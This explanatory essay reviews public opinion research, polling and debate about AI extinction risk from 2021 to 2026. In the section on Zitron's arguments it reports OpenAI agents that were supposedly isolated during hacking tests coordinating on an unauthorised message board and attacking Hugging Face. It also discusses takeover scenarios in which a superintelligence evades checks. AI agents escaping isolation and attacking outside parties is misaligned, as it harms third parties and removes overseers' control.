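*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether extinction stories distract individual readers. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

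Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
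| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.*

Headlines about extinction raised people's worry about it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the researchers asked the same question on a ten-point scale in June, the effect was 0.31 points and no longer significant after correction. In February, the headlines also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, rather than distracting from them.

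In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, as the distraction argument predicts. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, where 0.05 is the usual limit). But the June experiment had more participants and found no such drop, so the May result was probably due to chance. In June, every group, including people who had just read about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

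The paper's title slightly overstates these mixed results. Emma Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

The experiments also tested only part of the argument. Participants saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, and the survey reminded them of immediate harms by asking about them. Editors with limited front-page space and committees with limited hearing time have to choose which AI issues to leave out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

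Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks the warnings distract from present harms. He wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion that September, and he thinks this has happened about once a year since the pause letter. He may be right about that month, but in the news coverage from 2022 to 2024 that Allaham and colleagues studied, about seven times as many articles mentioned societal harms as existential risk. To show lasting distraction, critics would need a case in which work on a present harm lost time or money because of the extinction debate.

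### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics argue that people at AI companies help sell their products when they warn of extinction. In this view, the companies need investors and customers to believe that the products are extraordinarily powerful, and any product that could kill everyone must be.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings about AI also work as advertising, "intentional or not". He accepts that the danger may be real and the people warning of it sincere. His argument is hard to refute because he claims no more than that. Other critics go further and treat the sales value as a reason to disbelieve the warnings, which doesn't follow, since a true statement can also be profitable.

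AI companies have reasons both to publicise the risks of their products and to play them down. Swoboda and colleagues note that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of what they sell, because politicians who are alarmed pass laws. In 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to American regulators that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting risks. A company that thought fear was good for business would have had less reason to do that. But executives who dislike a specific account of a failed test, because it embarrasses the company, may still welcome a vague warning about future systems that makes the product seem impressive.

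Serazio's own research complicates his case. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and empowerment, showing chatbots organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. So if the prospect of extinction helps to sell AI, it must do so mainly with investors.

Some people have also risked or given up money to warn about AI. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back. These decisions are good evidence that both men meant what they said, though they could still be wrong.

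The basic argument behind the warnings also predates AI companies' chatbots, so nobody could have invented it to market them. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists let the industry set the terms of the debate because they assume that the people who build AI know best. He describes a BBC interviewer whose only response was "Wow" when Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable". Journalists should have asked where the number came from. But Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made their case from outside the industry, so it can't be dismissed as the industry's own story.

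Marketing is a good explanation for why some executives repeat the warnings and why investors tolerate them, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. The critics also have things to sell, and Zitron's article on Coxon begins with a request to subscribe.

### Are the technology and its finances weaker than claimed?

The first of Zitron's two arguments is that language models are cloud software that large companies run. Software has no plans of its own, he argues, so when it does damage, the cause is bad programming or a careless company, and talking about AI escaping control excuses the people responsible.

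His main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, which explains why the models had the skill and inclination to hack but not why they attacked a company outside the test. METR, the nonprofit that investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI can be entirely to blame for this and still have lost control of its software, which is roughly what Coxon was accusing the companies of.

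Zitron also scoffs at Coxon's claim that an AI could make 10,000 copies of itself, because a large model takes up terabytes of memory. The objection is reasonable against the idea of a model hiding on home computers, which couldn't run it, but weaker for data centres, where one stored copy can already serve thousands of conversations at once.

The second argument is that AI is a financial bubble. Zitron expects the companies' debts to go bad and ordinary people to pay for it through their pension funds and insurance premiums. Part of this worry is now mainstream. According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system.

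A company can lose money on a technology that works. Investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s and on the internet in 2000, yet both technologies kept spreading. A crash in AI investment would slow development, perhaps for years, which would matter a great deal to anyone who fears that superintelligence is close, but it wouldn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

### Do the scenarios rest on untested assumptions?

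The sceptics' best argument is that Yudkowsky's case depends on a long series of steps, all of which have to happen. These include somebody building a superintelligence with harmful aims, the system getting the means to kill people, and nobody stopping it. None of this has ever happened, so a probability such as 10% is a guess.

Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, disputes the first step in the argument for the warnings. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that companies get round this by saying their models will work it out for themselves, which he calls a "warmed-over version" of a story from the 1960s. Newport is right that the companies have not shown that a model can improve itself all the way to superintelligence, though the age of the idea is not an argument against it.

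In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) focuses on the later steps in extinction scenarios. He argues that making a bioweapon is hard in practice, that launching a nuclear missile takes several people, and that big banks keep backups disconnected from the internet. Sharp, who writes a newsletter and calls himself a relative outsider to technology, thinks people who warn of extinction assume that everyone else will be helpless.

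Some critics name points at which people could intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would be better than us at persuasion and planning, so it could get past any checkpoint that comes after it is built. They think decisions made beforehand are more promising. Pinker's advice is a decision of that kind, and on that point he agrees with the people who signed the pause letter.

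Their answer relies too heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If the machine is by definition better than humans at everything, no list of defences can be enough, which is why Sharp calls such fears unfalsifiable. His objection has some merit, because bank backups and launch procedures exist, while a machine that can overcome all of them is hypothetical.

*Big bang, low bar* offers a better reply, which accepts the uncertainty. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. Critics who think the 10% figure is made up still have to say whether their own figure is low enough to ignore, and why.

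Josh Marshall, founder of the political site Talking Points Memo, comes close to accepting this. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he compares the probability estimates to a late-night student conversation and doubts that the people making them know much about biology or weapons. But he had also noticed left-leaning critics dismissing Coxon by reflex, and he thought this was too easy. Kagan-Kans (2026) had made a similar complaint in February in *The left is missing out on AI*, writing that the American left was hating, mocking and ignoring AI all at once.

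Bode's version of the argument is weaker. He says there is no evidence that software is about to gain "full human awareness", but the warning doesn't depend on such awareness.

### Whose predictions have held up?

People on both sides have made claims that can be checked.

| Made | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Too early; hospitals still need radiologists |
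| February 2019 | OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked: the full GPT-2 is too dangerous to release | Wrong; OpenAI released it that November and had seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| 2022 | Marcus: by 2029 AI won't be able to turn any published mathematical proof into a form that computers can check | Nearly overtaken |
| 2022 | Marcus: by 2029 AI won't be able to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Still stands |
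| June 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor: scaling will run out | No date given, so hard to judge |
| July 2024 | Zitron: to last more than two years, OpenAI must raise more than any start-up in history | OpenAI survived by raising record sums |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Too early for the software industry as a whole |
| May 2025 | Amodei: within one to five years AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs | Open until 2030 |
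| September 2026 | Amodei: in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | Open until September 2027 |

Sceptics have mostly been wrong about what AI can do. Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and GPT-4 came out a year later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In the newsletter that discussed Coxon, Marcus asked whether OpenAI had used other mathematicians' data to solve it, and no longer questioned whether AI could do such work.

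In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call the evidence for doom scenarios thin or "even nonexistent". *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) recommended the book to anxious readers after Coxon's thread. Agents have since attacked real companies without anyone telling them to, so "nonexistent" is no longer defensible, though "thin" still is for extinction.

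The sceptics have been more accurate about AI's reliability. Marcus correctly predicted in December 2022 that GPT-4 would still make foolish mistakes and invent facts. In February 2026, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology was still trying to measure the gap between what models can do and how reliably they do it.

People who warn about AI have more often been wrong about how fast it would change the world. Hinton was right that software would become good at reading scans, but radiologists do many other things and hospitals change slowly. This fits the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its abilities. Kapoor and his colleagues still take the dangers seriously enough to want society to prepare for them.

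Hospitals' slowness to adopt AI is less reassuring if the danger is an AI that acts without anyone having adopted it, as the agents did at Hugging Face. Amodei's warning about a swarm can be tested because it has a deadline. If no model has come close to being able to do what he describes by the end of September 2027, Sharp will have a stronger case than he has now.

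## 2021 to 2026: what surveys and experiments show about public belief and action

Pollsters broadly agree that Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021. Their estimates of how many expect it to cause a catastrophe differ, mainly because they ask in different ways. They publish little about where people picked up these worries, so readers have to infer what podcasts, videos and posts contributed.

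### How concern has grown

Pew Research Center has the best long series because it has asked national samples every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest answers came from 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. These figures and those below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

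| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50–64 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% | 59% |

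Almost all of the national rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The national level has hardly changed since, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

The question measures a general mood, so someone who is tired of customer service chatbots can truthfully answer "more concerned than excited" without having heard of superintelligence.

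Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. An older survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries found mostly worry in the richer countries and more enthusiasm in the developing ones, according to a review in Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Most of the detailed polling on extinction is American, and its results may not hold elsewhere.

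Brauner and his colleagues also asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The public therefore can't simply have adopted the average expert's views. If experts shaped public opinion, the worried minority of experts probably had more influence than the rest.

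### Why polls on extinction range from 27% to 73%

In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It repeated the question in late 2024 (MarketingProfs) and twice in the first half of 2025 (YouGov 2025). In October 2025, a YouGov survey for Yahoo instead asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity (YouGov 2025).

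Three other pollsters asked about AI in 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll for the online magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered an online poll that Public First ran for POLITICO in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

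| Reported by | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| MarketingProfs | 1,110 adults, November–December 2024 | The same | 36% |
| YouGov | 1,112 adult citizens, June 2025 | The same | 43% |
| YouGov | 1,770 adults, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
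| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The highest figure comes from the question with the mildest wording. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten human survival", and people can be somewhat concerned about a threat they think will probably never arrive. POLITICO's 63% includes 26% who chose "moderate", a word that could mean a 3% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. Only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain.

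Yahoo and The Argument both asked about likelihood in their polls, but one figure is nearly twice the other. Yahoo's question covered any time in the future. Its results include no "not sure" answers, so people without an opinion may have picked a side. Registered voters may also differ from adults in general.

People tend to agree with predictions that pollsters read to them. In the Yahoo survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least about a quarter of respondents must have called both predictions likely, though the two are very hard to reconcile. These people were probably guessing about something they had rarely thought about.

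The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), based on an October 2025 survey, found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. A journalist who reported only one of these figures could make the public seem fearful or hopeful without stating anything false.

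Naming a cause also raises worry. In a 2023 survey, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. When it then listed nine possible causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons alone. Logically, the second figure should not be higher than the first, since nuclear weapons are only one way humanity could end. AI came fifth on the list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and just ahead of an act of God.

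Campaign groups sometimes go further and describe the danger in the question itself. For its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress posted, Bullfinch Group asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", then gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Surprisingly, only 63% said yes.

Some changes of wording made no clear difference. YouGov's 46% in April 2023 matched the result of a much larger poll it had run earlier that month, even though the earlier poll first mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's warning, and 60% with the warning and a reply from critics. With about 330 people per version, chance could easily explain those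 gaps.

The choice of answers makes more difference. POLITICO asked people to choose between pausing AI, because it is already "good enough", and continuing to develop it, and they preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. POLITICO's poll does support the claim that about half the country wants a pause, but many of those people would probably choose something milder if a pollster offered it.

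### Why people who expect extinction worry more about other things

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all voters, did not name it.

People answer differently when they rate concerns than when they rank them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents can rate everything on such a list as important. When people have to rank their concerns, they place extinction below jobs, as they did in the Seismic Foundation's ranking.

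Losing a job to AI is also easier to imagine than being killed by it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old Minnesota truck driver, told the AP he could picture self-driving trucks running on I-35 all day and night. Few people could describe how a superintelligence would kill them, or say what they would do about it. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

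In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation. In a YouGov survey, 41% feared that some technology would end the human race, but more than 80% worried about technology's effects on misinformation and on privacy.

Many people also expect AI to harm others but not themselves. In the Yahoo survey, 47% thought AI would be mostly bad for humanity, while 32% thought it would be mostly bad for their own lives. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, only 35% of workers feared that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. This may explain much of the gap between belief and priorities, because voters who expect AI to harm society but not their own households would still vote on concerns such as grocery prices.

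Many of those who fear extinction may not have Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents causing harm by themselves. Someone who expects a dictator to use AI to start a nuclear war could be counted in the 63% or the 73% without accepting any claim about alignment.

### Did independent commentators cause the change?

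Pew's figure jumped between 2022 and 2023, so the popular videos of 2025 can't have caused that rise. The *Bankless* interview and the open letters of 2023 could have contributed, but ChatGPT was also spreading in that period, and the number of news articles on AI rose sixfold. National averages can't show how much each contributed.

The audiences of single videos are also too small to move a national poll. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a rise of 15 points represents some 40 million people. AI in Context's film about *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025. Even on the generous assumptions that every view came from a different American adult and that 22% of them changed their minds (the rate that the Existential Risk Observatory estimated for its own material), the film would have persuaded about two million people, or 0.7% of adults. To move a national poll,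 commentators need many such successes, or newspapers and television to repeat what they say.

The share of people worried about extinction in YouGov's polls fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, while Pew's measure of the general mood stayed at around half. The fall fits agenda-setting, since the first poll came days after the open letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, and people may have stopped thinking about extinction once fewer reporters were asking about it.

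The share of Americans worried about extinction then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. *AI 2027* came out between those surveys, but a more general worsening of opinion about AI explains the results better. Over the same three months, the share expecting AI to harm society rose by seven points, and so did the share who didn't trust it to give accurate information. A story about rogue superintelligence wouldn't obviously make people doubt a chatbot's facts. The rise in extinction worry was also not much larger than sampling error alone could produce.

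The best evidence that creators influence concern about AI comes from adults under 30. They are nearly five times as likely as those over 65 to get news regularly from influencers, and they are the only age group whose concern has risen strongly since 2023. But they also have more reason to fear for their careers. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Young people can learn from their own job searches that work is scarce, although creators may have persuaded some of them that AI is the reason.

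Worry about AI in daily life and worry about extinction from AI also vary differently with age. In 2023 Pew found that young adults were less concerned than people over 65 about AI in daily life (42% against 61%). The same year YouGov found that young adults were twice as concerned as older people about extinction from AI (60% against 30%). Young people were also more worried about asteroids and alien invasion, so at least part of the age gap in worry about extinction has nothing to do with AI.

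Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March survey in the same series as the September one, found that AI use was rising while opinions of AI worsened. The evidence on individual users is mixed. In 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to benefit society, while 27% expected it to do harm. The two results are compatible, because a person can be impressed by a tool and still fear what its successors may do. Frequent users are also younger than average, which could explain some of their worry in 2023.

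The polls from September 2026 don't test whether one post can change public opinion. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, an article on the commentary blog SmarterArticles (2026), says the week of Coxon's resignation "did move the numbers" and cites POLITICO's 63%. But it gives no earlier result for the same question, so the figure doesn't show a change.

Public opinion changed little where polls can be compared. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought AI was developing too fast at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. The questions differ slightly, so these polls could miss a small rise, but probably not a large one.

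Coxon's thread and the replies from Anthropic's staff may have affected trust more than worry. About half of POLITICO's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. That second view is much more common among independent critics than among the public.

A better study would ask the same people every few months how they feel about AI and which programmes, creators and newspapers they follow. If those who start following a source then become more worried than similar people who don't, the source is a plausible cause, although growing worry could also have led them to it.

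### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, its co-author, spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised objections, for example that language models might learn human values from human writing. Audience members answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 people whose two responses could be matched.

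The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted "40–60%" as 50% and "60–80%" as 70%. If the audience's middle estimate rose from 59% to 61%, the reported median would rise by 20 points.

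People who said they had known little about the argument beforehand changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. An argument plausibly has most effect on people who haven't met it before. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who have just changed their minds may decide that they can't have known much beforehand, which would produce the same pattern.

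The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers asked for a similar estimate in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though people in the Harvard study were also told to assume that nobody outside the companies would do much to restrain them. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would. Soares was promoting the book as well as studying its effect, and he and Kestin disclose most of these weaknesses.

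The study had no comparison group and no follow-up survey. It shows that an hour of discussion can change some interested people's views by the end of the evening, but not whether the change lasted until April or how a sceptical audience would have reacted.

Experiments with random assignment give more reliable answers and, so far, have found smaller effects. In Hoes and Gilardi's distraction experiments, headlines about extinction raised worry about it only slightly, though five short news items are weaker exposure than a film or a long interview. Researchers could show *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* to half of a random sample, show the other half something unrelated, and question everyone again a month later. A funder could pay for such a study for the price of one or two sponsored videos at creators' usual rates.

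### Marches, emails and data centres

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched with the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug through King's Cross in London, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest protest yet on AI safety specifically, and Joseph Miller, who runs its British branch, said that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last". The scenario *AI 2027* had included a protest of 10,000 people in Washington that year.

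SmarterArticles treats the march as proof that the public's fear of extinction leads to almost no action, but it compares a British march with American polls. The march also took place months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to either event. The blog adds that Gallup left AI off its March list of 16 national worries, but Gallup chose the list, so the omission doesn't show whether people would have named AI themselves.

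Still, 300 is a small number in a city of nine million, and some later gatherings were no bigger. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) illustrated the AP's report on its October poll with a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

Easier forms of action attract more people. About 2,000 emails followed the Siliconversations video, more than six times the turnout in London. But legislators know that an email takes only a few minutes, so 2,000 emails may influence them less than 300 people who gave up a Saturday.

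Concern about data centres has had far more political effect than concern about human extinction. The issue turned two governors against data centres over the summer and had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections, as Ortutay and Sanders reported. A data centre is built at a known site, needs a planning hearing and visibly affects electricity bills. Its neighbours can win by stopping that one building, but they can't stop superintelligence through a county zoning board. AI safety groups didn't create this opposition. Elena Schlossberg had been fighting data centres in Virginia for years before ChatGPT existed.

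Politicians have public support for regulating AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction, but 60% of his 2024 voters told POLITICO they saw at least a moderate risk.

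Politicians can safely ignore such support while only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues. Jain thinks that could change fast, as it did with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer politically once it happened. If he is right, a serious accident would do more than podcasts to make people vote on their beliefs about AI. Opinion on AI's pace had not shifted much by October, evidently because the summer's attacks by AI agents weren't serious enough or didn't affect enough people.

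### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in 2026. If someone believes that a company is about to kill their family, attacking its chief executive can look to them like self-defence. People in the AI safety movement have worried about this too, including in responses on the Effective Altruism Forum to Yudkowsky's TIME article.

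The reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a ban and enforce it, and private violence does nothing to bring that about. An attack on one executive wouldn't stop his company or its competitors, and it would make others who hold the same view easier to dismiss. Company leaders have also said publicly that AI might cause extinction, so if the warning itself is to blame, the people who signed the 2023 statement, including Altman, share the blame.

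Opinion polls can't show whether a message about AI risk led someone to violence. If a message reaches ten million people and makes one of them violent, a survey of 2,000 will almost certainly miss that person. The evidence would have to come from the case itself: what the attacker had read, whether they read it before they wanted to hurt someone, and what else was going on in their life.
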